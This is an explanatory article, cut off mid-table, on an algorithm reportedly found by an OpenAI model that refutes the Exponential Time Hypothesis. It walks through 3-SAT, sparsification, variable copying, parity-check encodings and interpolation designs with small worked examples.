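# The algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026

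## The satisfiability problem and the conjectured lower bound

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the field that studies how much time and memory a computation needs. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego posed it in 1999. It sets a lower bound on the running time of every algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem about true-or-false variables, by stating that the time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists have since derived hundreds of other lower bounds from it, for problems on graphs, in geometry and elsewhere. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, developed by one of its AI models, that disproves ETH by solving 3-SAT faster than the conjectured bound allows.

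### Formulas and their satisfying assignments

A Boolean variable is either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₂ or ¬x₂. A clause joins literals with OR (written ∨), so it is true if at least one of its literals is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with AND (written ∧), so it is true only if all of its clauses are true. A k-CNF formula is a CNF formula in which each clause has at most k literals. The number of variables is n, the number of clauses is m, and the density of a formula is m/n.

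Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use an example small enough to check by hand:

F = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Three variables have 2³ = 8 possible assignments. Five of them satisfy F: the four in which x₂ is true, and the one in which x₂ is false and x₁ and x₃ are both true. Adding a clause can only remove assignments from this list. The clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) fails only when x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, so adding it to F leaves four. Adding the one-literal clauses (¬x₁) and (¬x₂) to F instead makes it unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment satisfies it, because x₁ and x₂ must then both be false and the clause (x₁ ∨ x₂) fails.

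k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a k-CNF formula has at least one satisfying assignment, and #k-SAT is the problem of counting such assignments. 3-SAT is k-SAT with k = 3. The formula F is satisfiable and has 5 satisfying assignments. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero, so any algorithm for #k-SAT also solves k-SAT in the same time. The algorithm can also be used to find a satisfying assignment, if one exists, by fixing the variables one at a time. This procedure sets x₁ to true and counts again. If the count is still positive, it keeps that value, and otherwise it sets x₁ to false. Doing this for all n variables takes n further counts.

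A method for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable does not give an easy way to count its satisfying assignments. For formulas with two literals per clause, a fast method of deciding has existed for decades, but no polynomial-time method of counting is known. An algorithm that counts satisfying assignments therefore does more than is needed to refute ETH.

3-SAT matters beyond logic because it is NP-complete, which means that any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into it. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, lists chip design, scheduling and cryptography as fields with practical problems that can be written as 3-SAT.

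### Exhaustive search and subexponential time

The obvious algorithm tries all 2^n assignments and checks each one against every clause. This exhaustive search needs little memory, since it stores only the current assignment and a running count, but each additional variable doubles its running time. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

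An algorithm can improve on 2^n in two ways. The first is to lower the exponent by a constant factor, for example to n/3. The resulting time, 2^(n/3), is far smaller than 2^n but still exponential, because adding three variables always doubles it. The second is to use an exponent that shrinks relative to n as n grows. Complexity theorists call such a running time subexponential and write it as 2^(o(n)), where o(n) stands for any quantity whose ratio to n tends to 0. Both 2^(n/log n) and 2^(√n) are subexponential. The table gives the exponents n/3, n/log n and √n at three input sizes, with logarithms to base 2.

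| Number of variables n | n/3 | n/log n | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 341 | 102 | 32 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 349,525 | 52,429 | 1,024 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 3.7 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^10 | 1,048,576 |

The ratio of the exponent to n is always a third in the first column. It falls from a tenth to a twentieth to a fortieth in the middle column, and from 1/32 to about a millionth in the last. Because the ratio can fall as slowly as it does in the middle column, a subexponential bound may drop below an exponential one only when n is very large. The time 2^(n/log n) eventually drops below 2^(δn) for every fixed δ above 0, but it drops below 2^(0.01n) only once log n exceeds 100, which means more than 2^100 variables.

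A subexponential algorithm can still be much slower than a polynomial-time one, the usual standard for efficiency. Even 2^(√n) grows faster than every fixed polynomial (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is therefore compatible with P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

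### ETH and its strong version

ETH is the conjecture that, for some fixed δ above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) time in the worst case. An algorithm may still solve many formulas much faster. The conjecture does not specify a value for δ, so an algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) time would not refute it. Refuting it requires algorithms that run in less than 2^(δn) time for every δ above 0.

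Both this conjecture and the stronger one that grew out of it can be stated using one number for each clause width. Let s_k be the greatest lower bound of the values δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(δn), up to a constant factor. Exhaustive search shows that s_k is at most 1 (the time to check each assignment does not affect this bound). The numbers cannot decrease as k grows, because every 3-CNF formula is also a 4-CNF formula, and so on. ETH is the statement that s_3 is above 0. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the statement that s_k approaches 1 as k grows. Equivalently, for every ε above 0 there is some clause width k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). If SETH is true, exhaustive search is close to the best possible method once clauses are long enough.

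SETH implies ETH, so an algorithm that refutes ETH refutes both. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point and gives examples of how the two conjectures were used. In one example, ETH implies that finding a largest clique (a set of vertices that are all joined to one another) in a graph with n vertices takes time exponential in n. Such proofs translate a formula into a graph, so that a fast algorithm for the graph problem would give one for 3-SAT.

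The translation usually produces a graph whose size depends on the number of clauses as well as the number of variables, and a 3-CNF formula can have on the order of n³ clauses. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved this problem with sparsification, a procedure that rewrites one formula as many formulas, each with a bounded number of clauses per variable. Sparsification, which OpenAI's algorithm also uses, made ETH usable as a starting point for proofs about other problems.

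In 1990, before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture of the same type, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out algorithms that decide the satisfiability of CNF formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above 0. This excludes an exponent like √L but allows one like L/log L.

### Why the conjectures seemed safe

ETH had not been proved, and a proof would also have shown that P ≠ NP. The main evidence for ETH was that researchers trying to solve 3-SAT faster had lowered the base of the exponential in the running time many times but had never reached subexponential time.

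A simple search can beat 2^n. At most seven of the eight ways to set a clause's three variables satisfy it, so a search that fixes variables clause by clause tries at most 7^(n/3) combinations, or about 1.913^n. In 1985 Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer reduced the base to about 1.618 by choosing the branches more carefully. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm is simpler and much faster. It starts from a random assignment, picks an unsatisfied clause, flips one of that clause's variables at random, and repeats this for about 3n steps before restarting from a new random assignment. If a satisfying assignment exists, each run finds one with a probability of roughly (3/4)^n, so about (4/3)^n runs are enough.

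The best later results come from a different randomised algorithm, PPSZ, named after the initials of Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Zane. It goes through the variables in random order and gives each a random value, unless the clauses already force one. Timon Hertli's 2011 analysis gave it a base of about 1.308 for 3-SAT, and later refinements lowered that to about 1.307, for a running time of about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n). Counting solutions is slower. Konstantin Kutzkov's 2007 algorithm for #3-SAT takes about 1.642^n, or 2^(0.716n).

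The exponent for deciding 3-SAT had fallen from n to 0.694n to 0.415n to 0.386n, with very little of the improvement coming in the last two decades or so. One would expect this slowdown if the coefficient had a positive lower bound somewhere below 0.386, but also if researchers had got the most out of one family of methods, so the record alone was not enough to decide between the two explanations.

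The evidence for SETH was of the same kind. PPSZ works for every clause width k, but its saving over exhaustive search shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, and no other algorithm had a saving that stayed fixed as k grew. Some specialists doubted SETH. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, held the minority view that it is false, and in a 2019 essay on the likelihood of various conjectures he gave SETH less than even odds. In 2016 he had disproved a related conjecture by showing that a randomised verifier, given the right written proof, can confirm in about 2^(n/2) steps that a formula is unsatisfiable. Someone could doubt SETH without doubting ETH, because the numbers s_k could all have stayed below 0.9, say, with s_3 still above 0.

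### OpenAI's theorem

The OpenAI paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, shows that every one of these numbers is 0. Its main result, Theorem 1.1, gives a deterministic algorithm for #k-SAT for every fixed k. The algorithm uses polynomial space, and its running time is

(n+m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The notation O(·) hides a constant multiplier, which may depend on k but not on n or m. The first factor is polynomial in the size of the formula, so it does not affect whether the running time is subexponential. The exponent of the second factor is n multiplied by log log n / √log n. This multiplier tends to 0 as n grows, so the running time is subexponential, which contradicts ETH.

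For formulas of bounded density, where m is at most Dn for some fixed D, the second factor in the theorem's bound improves slightly to 2^O(n/√log n), with a hidden constant that depends on both D and k.

Both exponents fall very slowly relative to n. If the hidden constant were 1, and with natural logarithms as in the paper, the exponent in the general bound would be 0.46n for n around 10^43, which is worse than the 0.386n of the best earlier algorithms for deciding 3-SAT. It would fall below 0.1n only when n had more than 3,500 digits. The general bound is weaker than 2^(n/log n), and much weaker than 2^(√n). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, observe that the result therefore does not refute the older hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt, because for large enough n the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n but larger than n^(1−ε) for every fixed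 ε above 0. The theorem is about growth, and Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, notes that the OpenAI paper plainly describes its algorithm as not meant to be run.

Unlike Schöning's algorithm and PPSZ, which make random choices and decide satisfiability with a small chance of error, OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and counts the satisfying assignments exactly. It also uses only polynomial space, whereas a common way to save time on such problems is to store exponentially large tables of partial results.

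An unreleased internal OpenAI model found the algorithm, as Самойлова reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026). Accounts of the result give different dates because they refer to different steps. Dias and Lima write that OpenAI posted the preprint on 17 October 2026. Other researchers cite a later version, which *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) lists as "Revised October 25, 2026". OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A paper from Anthropic with an independent refutation has the same date, according to the reference list of *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026).

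The 17 October date seems to conflict with Brunner and colleagues, who date the first announcement to 26 October. It may refer to an early draft that only a few people saw. Before the release, OpenAI asked Williams to organise outside experts, including Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one.

### The order of the procedure

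OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. The sharp bounds of Theorem 1.1 come from the one in Appendix D, a tensor-network method that combines small tables of numbers. The body of the paper presents an interpolation algorithm whose bound has (log log n)² in place of log log n in the exponent. This bound is slightly weaker but still subexponential, and the algorithm shows more directly how counting can avoid a search through all assignments.

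To start, the algorithm either uses sparsification and further rewriting to produce formulas in which each variable occurs in only a few clauses, or replaces the clauses with equations that test whether a sum is even or odd.

The algorithm next introduces a parameter T and replaces each variable in the clauses with a mixture of variables whose weights depend on T. At T = 0, each mixture is the original variable. The sum that counts satisfying assignments becomes a polynomial H(T), and H(0) is the count. The algorithm chooses nonzero values of T, called evaluation points, and for each one divides the variables into groups. It chooses the points and groups so that, at each point, the clauses of one group depend on the variables of other groups only through a small number of weighted sums, called measurements.

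The algorithm then computes H and several of its derivatives at each evaluation point. Once it fixes the values of all the measurements, the groups no longer affect one another, so it can search each group separately and multiply the results. It repeats this for every combination of measurement values. For two independent groups of 50 variables, separate searches go through 2 · 2^50 assignments, compared with 2^100 for a joint search.

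In the last step, the algorithm recovers the count by calculating H(0), the one value it could not compute directly without searching all 2^n assignments. It can do this because enough values and derivatives at the evaluation points determine a polynomial of known degree.

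## Preparing the formula: few occurrences or parity checks

If H(T) has degree d, it has d + 1 coefficients, so the interpolation algorithm needs d + 1 values and derivatives to recover the count. Computing them takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm rewrites the formula to keep the degree low before it introduces T. OpenAI's paper gives two ways to do this. The clause-product form keeps the clauses and limits how often each variable occurs, while the parity form replaces the clauses with equations about whether sums are even or odd.

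### Why the degree depends on occurrences

Every clause has a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ this polynomial is 1 − (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃), because the subtracted product equals 1 only when all three literals are false. Multiplying the polynomials of all the clauses gives 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so summing this product over all assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments.

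To get H(T), the algorithm replaces each occurrence of a variable with a mixture of variables whose weights are polynomials in T of degree at most R. Each occurrence therefore adds at most R to the degree of the product. If the formula has M occurrences, H(T) has degree at most MR. If each of the n variables occurs at most three times, the degree is at most 3nR.

The algorithm has only about log n / log log n evaluation points, far fewer than the degree, so it makes up the difference with derivatives. It needs roughly q of them at each point, where q is the degree divided by the number of points. In the account by Dias and Lima, the derivatives at one point require

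∑ 2^j · (n choose j), for j from 0 to q,

separate sums. This number passes 2^n once q reaches about 0.23n, so the method can save time only if q is a small fraction of n, and it is subexponential only if that fraction tends to 0.

R is about √log n, so if the average variable occurs b times, q is about b · n · log log n / √log n, and b has to grow more slowly than √log n / log log n. A constant b, such as 3, meets this condition. A 3-CNF formula with on the order of n³ clauses fails it badly, because its average variable occurs about n² times.

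The algorithm limits how many times each variable occurs, although limiting the average would be enough to control the degree. The stricter limit removes heavily used variables, which would otherwise link many groups to one another when the algorithm divides the variables into groups. The limit is three because the algorithm splits a variable into copies, and each copy needs two occurrences to tie it to the other copies and one to replace an occurrence of the original variable.

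### Sparsification that preserves the count

Copying alone would not help with a dense formula, since a variable in a million clauses would become a million variables. The clause-product form therefore starts with sparsification, in a version suited to counting. For every clause width k and every ε above 0 there is a number Δ, depending only on k and ε, such that an algorithm can rewrite any k-CNF formula F with n variables as at most 2^(εn) k-CNF formulas on the same variables, with these properties:

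- Every satisfying assignment of F satisfies exactly one of the new formulas, and no other assignment satisfies any of them.
- In each new formula, every variable occurs in at most Δ clauses.

The rewriting takes 2^(εn) time, up to a polynomial factor, and Δ can be as small as (k/ε)^O(k). The count for F is the sum of the counts for the new formulas.

The original lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane was weaker. It guaranteed that an assignment satisfies F if and only if it satisfies at least one of the new formulas, but the same assignment could satisfy several of them, so the sum of their numbers of satisfying assignments could exceed the number for F. Chris Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi later improved the constants, and Holger Dell and colleagues adapted the lemma to counting.

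The proof repeatedly finds a large set of clauses that have some literals in common, as the encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis* describes, and replaces the formula with two simpler ones. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅),

in which both clauses contain x₁. If x₁ is true, both clauses are true and the other four variables are free, which gives 16 satisfying assignments. If x₁ is false, the clauses shrink to (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₄ ∨ x₅), which has 3 · 3 = 9. The total is 25.

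The original lemma shortened the clauses without also setting x₁ to false. This works for deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists. But nine assignments in which x₁ is true also satisfy the shortened clauses, so adding the two counts would give 34. The counting version adds the clause (¬x₁) to the formula with the shortened clauses, so that no assignment can satisfy both formulas.

The shared part can also be a set A of several literals. One of the two new formulas then requires at least one literal of A to be true, so the single clause A replaces all the clauses that contained A. The other requires every literal of A to be false, so those clauses lose the literals of A.

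The procedure must also decide when a set of clauses is large enough to be worth branching on. OpenAI's version, as Dias and Lima describe it, fixes an integer M and branches when at least M^j clauses of the same width share a set of literals, where j is the number of literals that each would have left without the shared ones. It treats the shortest clauses first and, among clauses of one width, the largest shared sets first. For a 3-CNF formula this means branching, in this order, on

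1. a literal that at least M two-literal clauses share,
2. a pair of literals that at least M three-literal clauses share,
3. a single literal that at least M² three-literal clauses share.

When none of these remains, every literal occurs in fewer than M two-literal clauses and fewer than M² three-literal clauses. Each variable has two literals, so it occurs in fewer than 2(M + M²) such clauses, or 220 when M = 10.

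Each branching turns one formula into two, but the procedure produces at most 2^(εn) formulas because the two outcomes are unequal. Whenever it sets shared literals to false, it creates at least M shorter clauses at once. Only a limited number of short clauses per variable can arise before the procedure branches on them, so any series of branchings contains few such steps. A series has at most a constant times n steps, and for large enough M there are at most 2^(εn) ways to place the few that set shared literals to false. A smaller ε requires a larger M, which makes the resulting formulas denser.

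A formula can still be hard after sparsification. In a random 3-CNF formula of fixed density, it is very unlikely that three clauses share a pair of literals, so the procedure can act on almost nothing except single literals that occur unusually often. Dias and Lima follow the branches in which these literals are true and show that, for large M, nearly all the clauses remain.

### Splitting clauses and copying variables

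If k is greater than 3, the algorithm next splits the longer clauses. The usual method in proofs about satisfiability would turn (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) into

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄),

with a new variable y. This keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable but changes the count. The original clause has 15 satisfying assignments, and the pair of clauses has 24, because y is free to take either value in the nine cases in which both x₁ ∨ x₂ and x₃ ∨ x₄ are true.

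The clause-product form instead requires y to equal x₁ ∨ x₂, which the three clauses (¬y ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂), (y ∨ ¬x₁) and (y ∨ ¬x₂) enforce. The clause (y ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) then replaces the original one. Since x₁ and x₂ determine y, the number of satisfying assignments stays at 15. A clause with k literals needs k − 3 new variables. After sparsification the number of clauses is proportional to n, so the number of new variables is too.

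What remains is to deal with variables that occur more than three times. Suppose that a variable x occurs in five clauses. The algorithm replaces it with five copies, x₁ to x₅, and puts a different copy in each of the five clauses. It then adds a cycle of two-literal clauses:

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₄ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₅ ∨ x₁).

The clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) means "if x₁, then x₂", because it fails only when x₁ is true and x₂ is false. If any copy is true, the next must be true, and so on around the cycle until all five are. So of the 32 ways to set the copies, only all true and all false satisfy the cycle. Without the last clause, which closes the cycle, six settings would work, because the copies could start out false and switch to true at any point along the chain.

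Each satisfying assignment of the old formula therefore matches exactly one of the new formula, in which every copy of x has the old value of x, so the number of satisfying assignments is unchanged. Each copy occurs three times. For example, x₁ occurs in one of the original clauses, in (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) and in (¬x₅ ∨ x₁). Craig Tovey used this construction in 1984 to show that satisfiability remains NP-complete when no variable occurs more than three times.

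Copying makes the formula considerably larger. Random 3-CNF formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at roughly 4.26 clauses per variable, and formulas at this density are standard hard test cases. Their average variable occurs 3 · 4.26 = 12.78 times. With one copy per occurrence, the formula grows from n to about 12.8n variables and from 4.26n to about 17n clauses. The total number of occurrences rises from 12.8n to about 38n, since each copy occurs two more times in its cycle.

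The bounds for the later steps apply to the new number of variables. The exponent of the interpolation algorithm is almost proportional to that number, so copying multiplies the exponent by about 12.8 in this case. The O(·) in the stated bounds hides this factor.

### What sparsification costs

For formulas of fixed density, the algorithm can skip sparsification, because copying already leaves a number of variables proportional to n. The clause-product form then has an exponent of order n(log log n)²/√log n. Formulas of unlimited density add two costs to this. There are up to 2^(εn) sparse formulas to count, and each of them has up to Δ clauses per variable, which become copies. The total exponent is at most about

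εn + Δ · n(log log n)²/√log n,

up to constant factors in the second term.

If ε is fixed, so is Δ, and the second term eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. This is enough to refute ETH, because for any δ > 0, choosing ε = δ/2 keeps the total time below 2^(δn) for all large enough n. The number of formulas does matter for statements finer than ETH. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026), a paper on graph problems, notes that a factor of 2^(εn) is harmless for ETH but too large to ignore in lower bounds with exponents such as s^α or s/(log s)^c. The paper therefore defines s as the total number of variables and clauses, and does not use sparsification.

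To get one algorithm with a subexponential running time, ε has to shrink as n grows, and Δ then grows. The threshold M^(k−1) for single literals suggests how fast. If M is about 1/ε, then Δ is about (1/ε)^(k−1). Ignoring powers of log log n, the two terms are equal when

ε = (1/ε)^(k−1)/√log n, or ε = 1/(log n)^(1/(2k)).

A smaller ε would make the copies too expensive, and a larger one would produce too many formulas. With the powers of log log n included, the exponent in OpenAI's paper for the clause-product form is of order

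n(log log n)^(k+1)/(log n)^(1/(2k)).

For k = 3 this is n(log log n)⁴/(log n)^(1/6), which is still o(n) because any fixed power of log n eventually outgrows any fixed power of log log n. The clause-product form therefore refutes ETH without codes or parity checks. The same holds for every other fixed k, but the saving shrinks as clauses get longer. The power of log n in the denominator is 1/6 for k = 3, 1/8 for k = 4 and 1/20 for k = 10.

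The independent algorithm from Anthropic also uses sparsification to handle general formulas. For fixed k, its exponent is of order m/√log m for m clauses and n log log n/√log n for n variables. Majdoddin traces the additional log log n to the logarithm of the sparsified formulas' density. Density enters the exponent only through this logarithm, so the algorithm loses much less to density than the clause-product form does.

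Majdoddin also points out that sparsification preserves which assignments satisfy every clause, but not how many clauses the other assignments satisfy. It therefore does not extend the result to dense cases of Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

### Parity checks in place of clauses

The parity form avoids most of the loss because the degree no longer depends on the number of clauses. It uses ideas from error-correcting codes, which protect data against noise. An error-correcting code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in at least some minimum number of positions. If noise flips only a few bits of a codeword, the original is still the closest codeword, so a receiver can restore it. A parity check requires a particular set of positions to contain an even number of ones. In a linear code, the codewords are exactly the strings that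 pass a fixed list of parity checks.

To apply this to a formula, we give each clause a bit, which is 1 if a given assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. The assignment satisfies the formula exactly when all the bits are 0. The clause-product form tests this directly, by looking at the clauses one by one. A parity check instead tests a list of clauses at once, by checking whether the assignment breaks an even number of them.

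A single parity check misses broken clauses when their number is even. For example, the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) has five satisfying assignments, but six assignments pass a parity check on its two clauses. The extra one sets all three variables to false, which breaks both clauses. The checks therefore have to overlap, so that when one list contains an even number of broken clauses, another contains an odd number.

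The Hamming code, one of the oldest error-correcting codes, shows how well this can work on a small scale. For seven clauses, it has three checks:

- clauses 1, 3, 5 and 7
- clauses 2, 3, 6 and 7
- clauses 4, 5, 6 and 7

If an assignment breaks only one or two of the seven clauses, at least one check fails. Some larger sets of broken clauses pass every check. For example, if clauses 1, 2 and 3 are broken, each check contains either two broken clauses or none. Of the 127 nonempty sets of broken clauses, the three checks detect 112 and miss 15. Those 15 are the nonzero codewords, and each contains at least three clauses.

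OpenAI's algorithm uses expander codes, whose checks come from an expander, a sparse graph in which every set of vertices up to a certain size has many connections to the rest. Each list of clauses can then be short, and a nonempty set of broken clauses can pass all the checks only if it is large. Large sets need further tests, but they are easier to detect because even a modest sample of clauses is likely to include some broken ones.

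Each check is an equation modulo 2, that is, in the arithmetic of 0 and 1 where 1 + 1 = 0. For the two-clause formula above, the polynomials that equal 1 when the clauses are broken are (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) and (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃). Modulo 2 their sum simplifies, and the check becomes

(1 + x₂)(x₁ + x₃) = 0.

It holds if x₂ is 1 or if x₁ and x₃ are equal, which gives the six assignments. In general, a check on a short list of clauses gives a sparse equation, one with few terms. For a list of any length, the equation's polynomial has degree at most k in the variables.

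Arithmetic modulo 2 could only show whether the number of satisfying assignments is even or odd. The parity form therefore replaces each equation with an integer lift, a polynomial with integer coefficients that carries the same information modulo 2. It multiplies the lifts, one factor per check, and sums over assignments as before. During the multiplication it discards every term divisible by a certain high power of two, which makes the algebra truncated. The count can still be recovered because it is at most 2^n, so its remainder after division by a large enough power of two determines it.

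Discarding terms can also keep the degree of a long product low. Expanding a product of N factors of the form 1 + 2a, with a different a in each, gives terms in which every a comes with a factor of 2, so a term with p of the a's has a factor of 2^p. Discarding multiples of 2^p therefore leaves only terms with fewer than p of the a's, however large N is.

According to Dias and Lima, the variables in the parity form occur n(log n)^O(1) times in total across the checks. In the clause-product form, that many occurrences would raise the degree bound by a power of log n and eliminate the saving. In the truncated algebra, however, the algorithm only has to recover a polynomial of degree O(nR), the same order as for a formula in which every variable occurs at most three times.

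A very dense formula still needs sparsification first, because every clause must be on at least one list and the lists have room for only n(log n)^O(1) clauses. But the parity form works even when the density grows like a power of log n, so ε can be much smaller than before. With ε = 1/log n, for example, sparsification produces at most 2^(n/log n) formulas, each with at most (k log n)^O(k) clauses per variable. The exponent n/log n is negligible compared with the exponent in the interpolation's running time.

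With the degree at O(nR), the number of derivatives at each evaluation point is of order n log log n/√log n. Choosing that many variables out of n contributes another factor of log log n to the exponent. This leads to the bound

2^O(n(log log n)²/√log n)

for every fixed k and every density. The clause width now affects only the hidden constant, where in the clause-product form it weakened the power of log n.

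### Which form to use

For formulas of fixed density, the two forms have exponents of the same order, and the clause-product form is simpler because it needs only variable copies and ordinary polynomial multiplication. For dense formulas, the parity form is much better. If every hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were natural, the general exponent of the clause-product form for k = 3 would fall permanently below n only when n had about 10^49 digits. Dias and Lima estimate that the parity form would reach this point when n had about 2,390 digits.

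The tensor-network method in Appendix D also treats sparse and dense formulas differently. It works directly from the clauses when m is at most n⌈log₂⌈log₂ n⌉⌉, and otherwise uses parity checks. For a million variables, the threshold is five clauses per variable.

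## Choosing the evaluation points and the groups of variables

Computing H(T) at an arbitrary value of T still means going through all 2^n assignments, because the clauses link the variables to one another. Dividing the variables differently does not help much with a random 3-CNF formula that has more than three clauses per variable. Dias and Lima prove that in such a formula it is almost certain that every set of between a third and two thirds of the variables shares at least a third of the clauses with the other variables. At the standard test density of 4.26 clauses per variable, at least 1.42n clauses therefore cross any such division. Copying the variables does not separate them either, because the cycles of two-literal clauses link the copies.

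The algorithm therefore computes H at a set X of evaluation points, where the groups affect one another only through measurements. In OpenAI's paper, a design consists of the groups and measurements at one point, together with the assignment of clauses to groups.

### Cutting a link

The formula F = (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), which has five satisfying assignments, shows how a mixture can remove a link. Its two clauses share x₂. Dias and Lima leave the first clause as it is and replace x₂ in the second with the mixture

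(1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃.

This equals x₂ at T = 0 and x₃ at T = 1. At T = 1 the second clause therefore becomes x₃ ∨ x₃, which no longer depends on x₂, so the variables split into the groups {1, 2} and {3}. The first group's clause has three satisfying assignments and the second group's has one, so H(1) = 3 · 1 = 3. For general T, summing the product of the clause polynomials over all assignments gives H(T) = 5 − 2T, which is 3 at T = 1 and the true count, 5, at T = 0.

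The weight of x₂ in this mixture is 1 − T. To cut a link at an evaluation point, the algorithm needs the weight of the original variable to be 1 at T = 0 and 0 at that point. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most R has at most R zeros, so the algorithm can cut any given link at no more than R of the points.

The simplest plan would be to cut every link between groups at every point. If the points are t₁, t₂ and so on, the weight

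(1 − T/t₁)(1 − T/t₂)(1 − T/t₃)…

is 1 at T = 0 and 0 at all of them. But its degree is |X|, so the degree of H could be as high as 3n|X|, and the algorithm would need about 3n derivatives at each point, far more than the 0.23n at which it becomes slower than exhaustive search.

R must therefore be much smaller than |X|. But if each occurrence of a variable can lose that variable at only R of the |X| points, then at most a fraction R/|X| of the occurrences lose their variable, averaged over the points. Most of the links between groups remain, and the algorithm needs another way to handle them.

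### What a design consists of

The remaining links pass through the measurements, which have integer weights. If all the weights are 1, a measurement equals the number of true variables in its sum.

A design at an evaluation point t consists of

- a division of the n variables into r groups, each with at most 2n/r variables
- an assignment of every clause to one of the groups
- at most 2εn measurements, counting those of all the groups together
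- weights for each measurement, whose absolute values sum to at most D.

The average group has n/r variables, so the limit of 2n/r allows groups of unequal size. Each measurement is an integer between −D and D, so it has at most 2D + 1 possible values.

The design also has to fit the mixtures. At T = t, the mixtures in a clause may contain the variables of the clause's own group in any proportions, but any part that comes from another group must be a combination of that group's measurements. For example, if a group has the measurements x₁ + x₂ and x₅, a clause of another group may depend on 3(x₁ + x₂) − x₅, but not on x₁ alone. If a group has no measurements, clauses of other groups cannot depend on its variables, so the algorithm must cut every link to it.

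All clauses share the same measurements. A thousand clauses that depend on x₁ + x₂ need only one measurement between them, so a few measurements can replace many links. The parity form works the same way, with a mixture for each variable in each parity check.

### How fixed measurements separate the groups

Once the algorithm has chosen a value for every measurement, anything that a clause depends on outside its own group is a known number, so the clause polynomial contains only variables from that group. The algorithm can then treat each group separately. It goes through the assignments of the group's variables, discards those that do not give the chosen measurement values, and multiplies the clause polynomials together for each remaining assignment. The sum of these products is the group's total.

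Multiplying the totals of all the groups gives the contribution of one combination of measurement values. Adding up the contributions of all combinations gives

H(t) = ∑ G₁(z) · G₂(z) · … · G_r(z),

where z runs over the combinations and G₁(z) is the total of the first group for the combination z. The result is exact because every assignment of the n variables produces one combination of measurement values and therefore enters the sum exactly once. Some combinations are impossible, such as one in which x₁ + x₂ is 2 and x₁ is 0. They contribute nothing, because no assignment of the group gives those values.

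The saving can be large even though the algorithm repeats the search for every combination. Take two groups of 50 variables, with a single measurement that counts the true variables in the first group. It has 51 possible values, and for each of them the algorithm goes through 2 · 2^50 assignments. That makes about 10^17 steps, compared with about 10^30 for a joint search. Each additional measurement multiplies the work again, by up to 2D + 1, so the number of combinations can reach

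(2D + 1)^(2εn).

Going through the combinations one at a time takes little memory because the algorithm stores only the current combination, the current assignment and some running totals. Dias and Lima also consider a variant that avoids listing every combination. If each group depends on the measurements of only a few others, dynamic programming can process the measurements one after another and keep tables of partial results. These tables can become very large, and OpenAI's algorithm does not use them.

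### An example with four variables

Let variables 1 and 2 form one group, with the clause x₁ ∨ x₂. Variables 3 and 4 form another, whose only clause has the polynomial

1 − (1 − s)(1 − x₃), where s = x₁ + x₂.

The second group depends on the first only through the measurement s, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Its weights are both 1, so their absolute values sum to 2.

For each s, the total of the first group is the number of ways to satisfy x₁ ∨ x₂ with s true variables. In the second group, the clause polynomial equals s if x₃ is 0 and 1 if x₃ is 1. No clause contains x₄, so it doubles the total to 2(s + 1).

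| s | Assignments of x₁ and x₂ | Total of the first group | Total of the second group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
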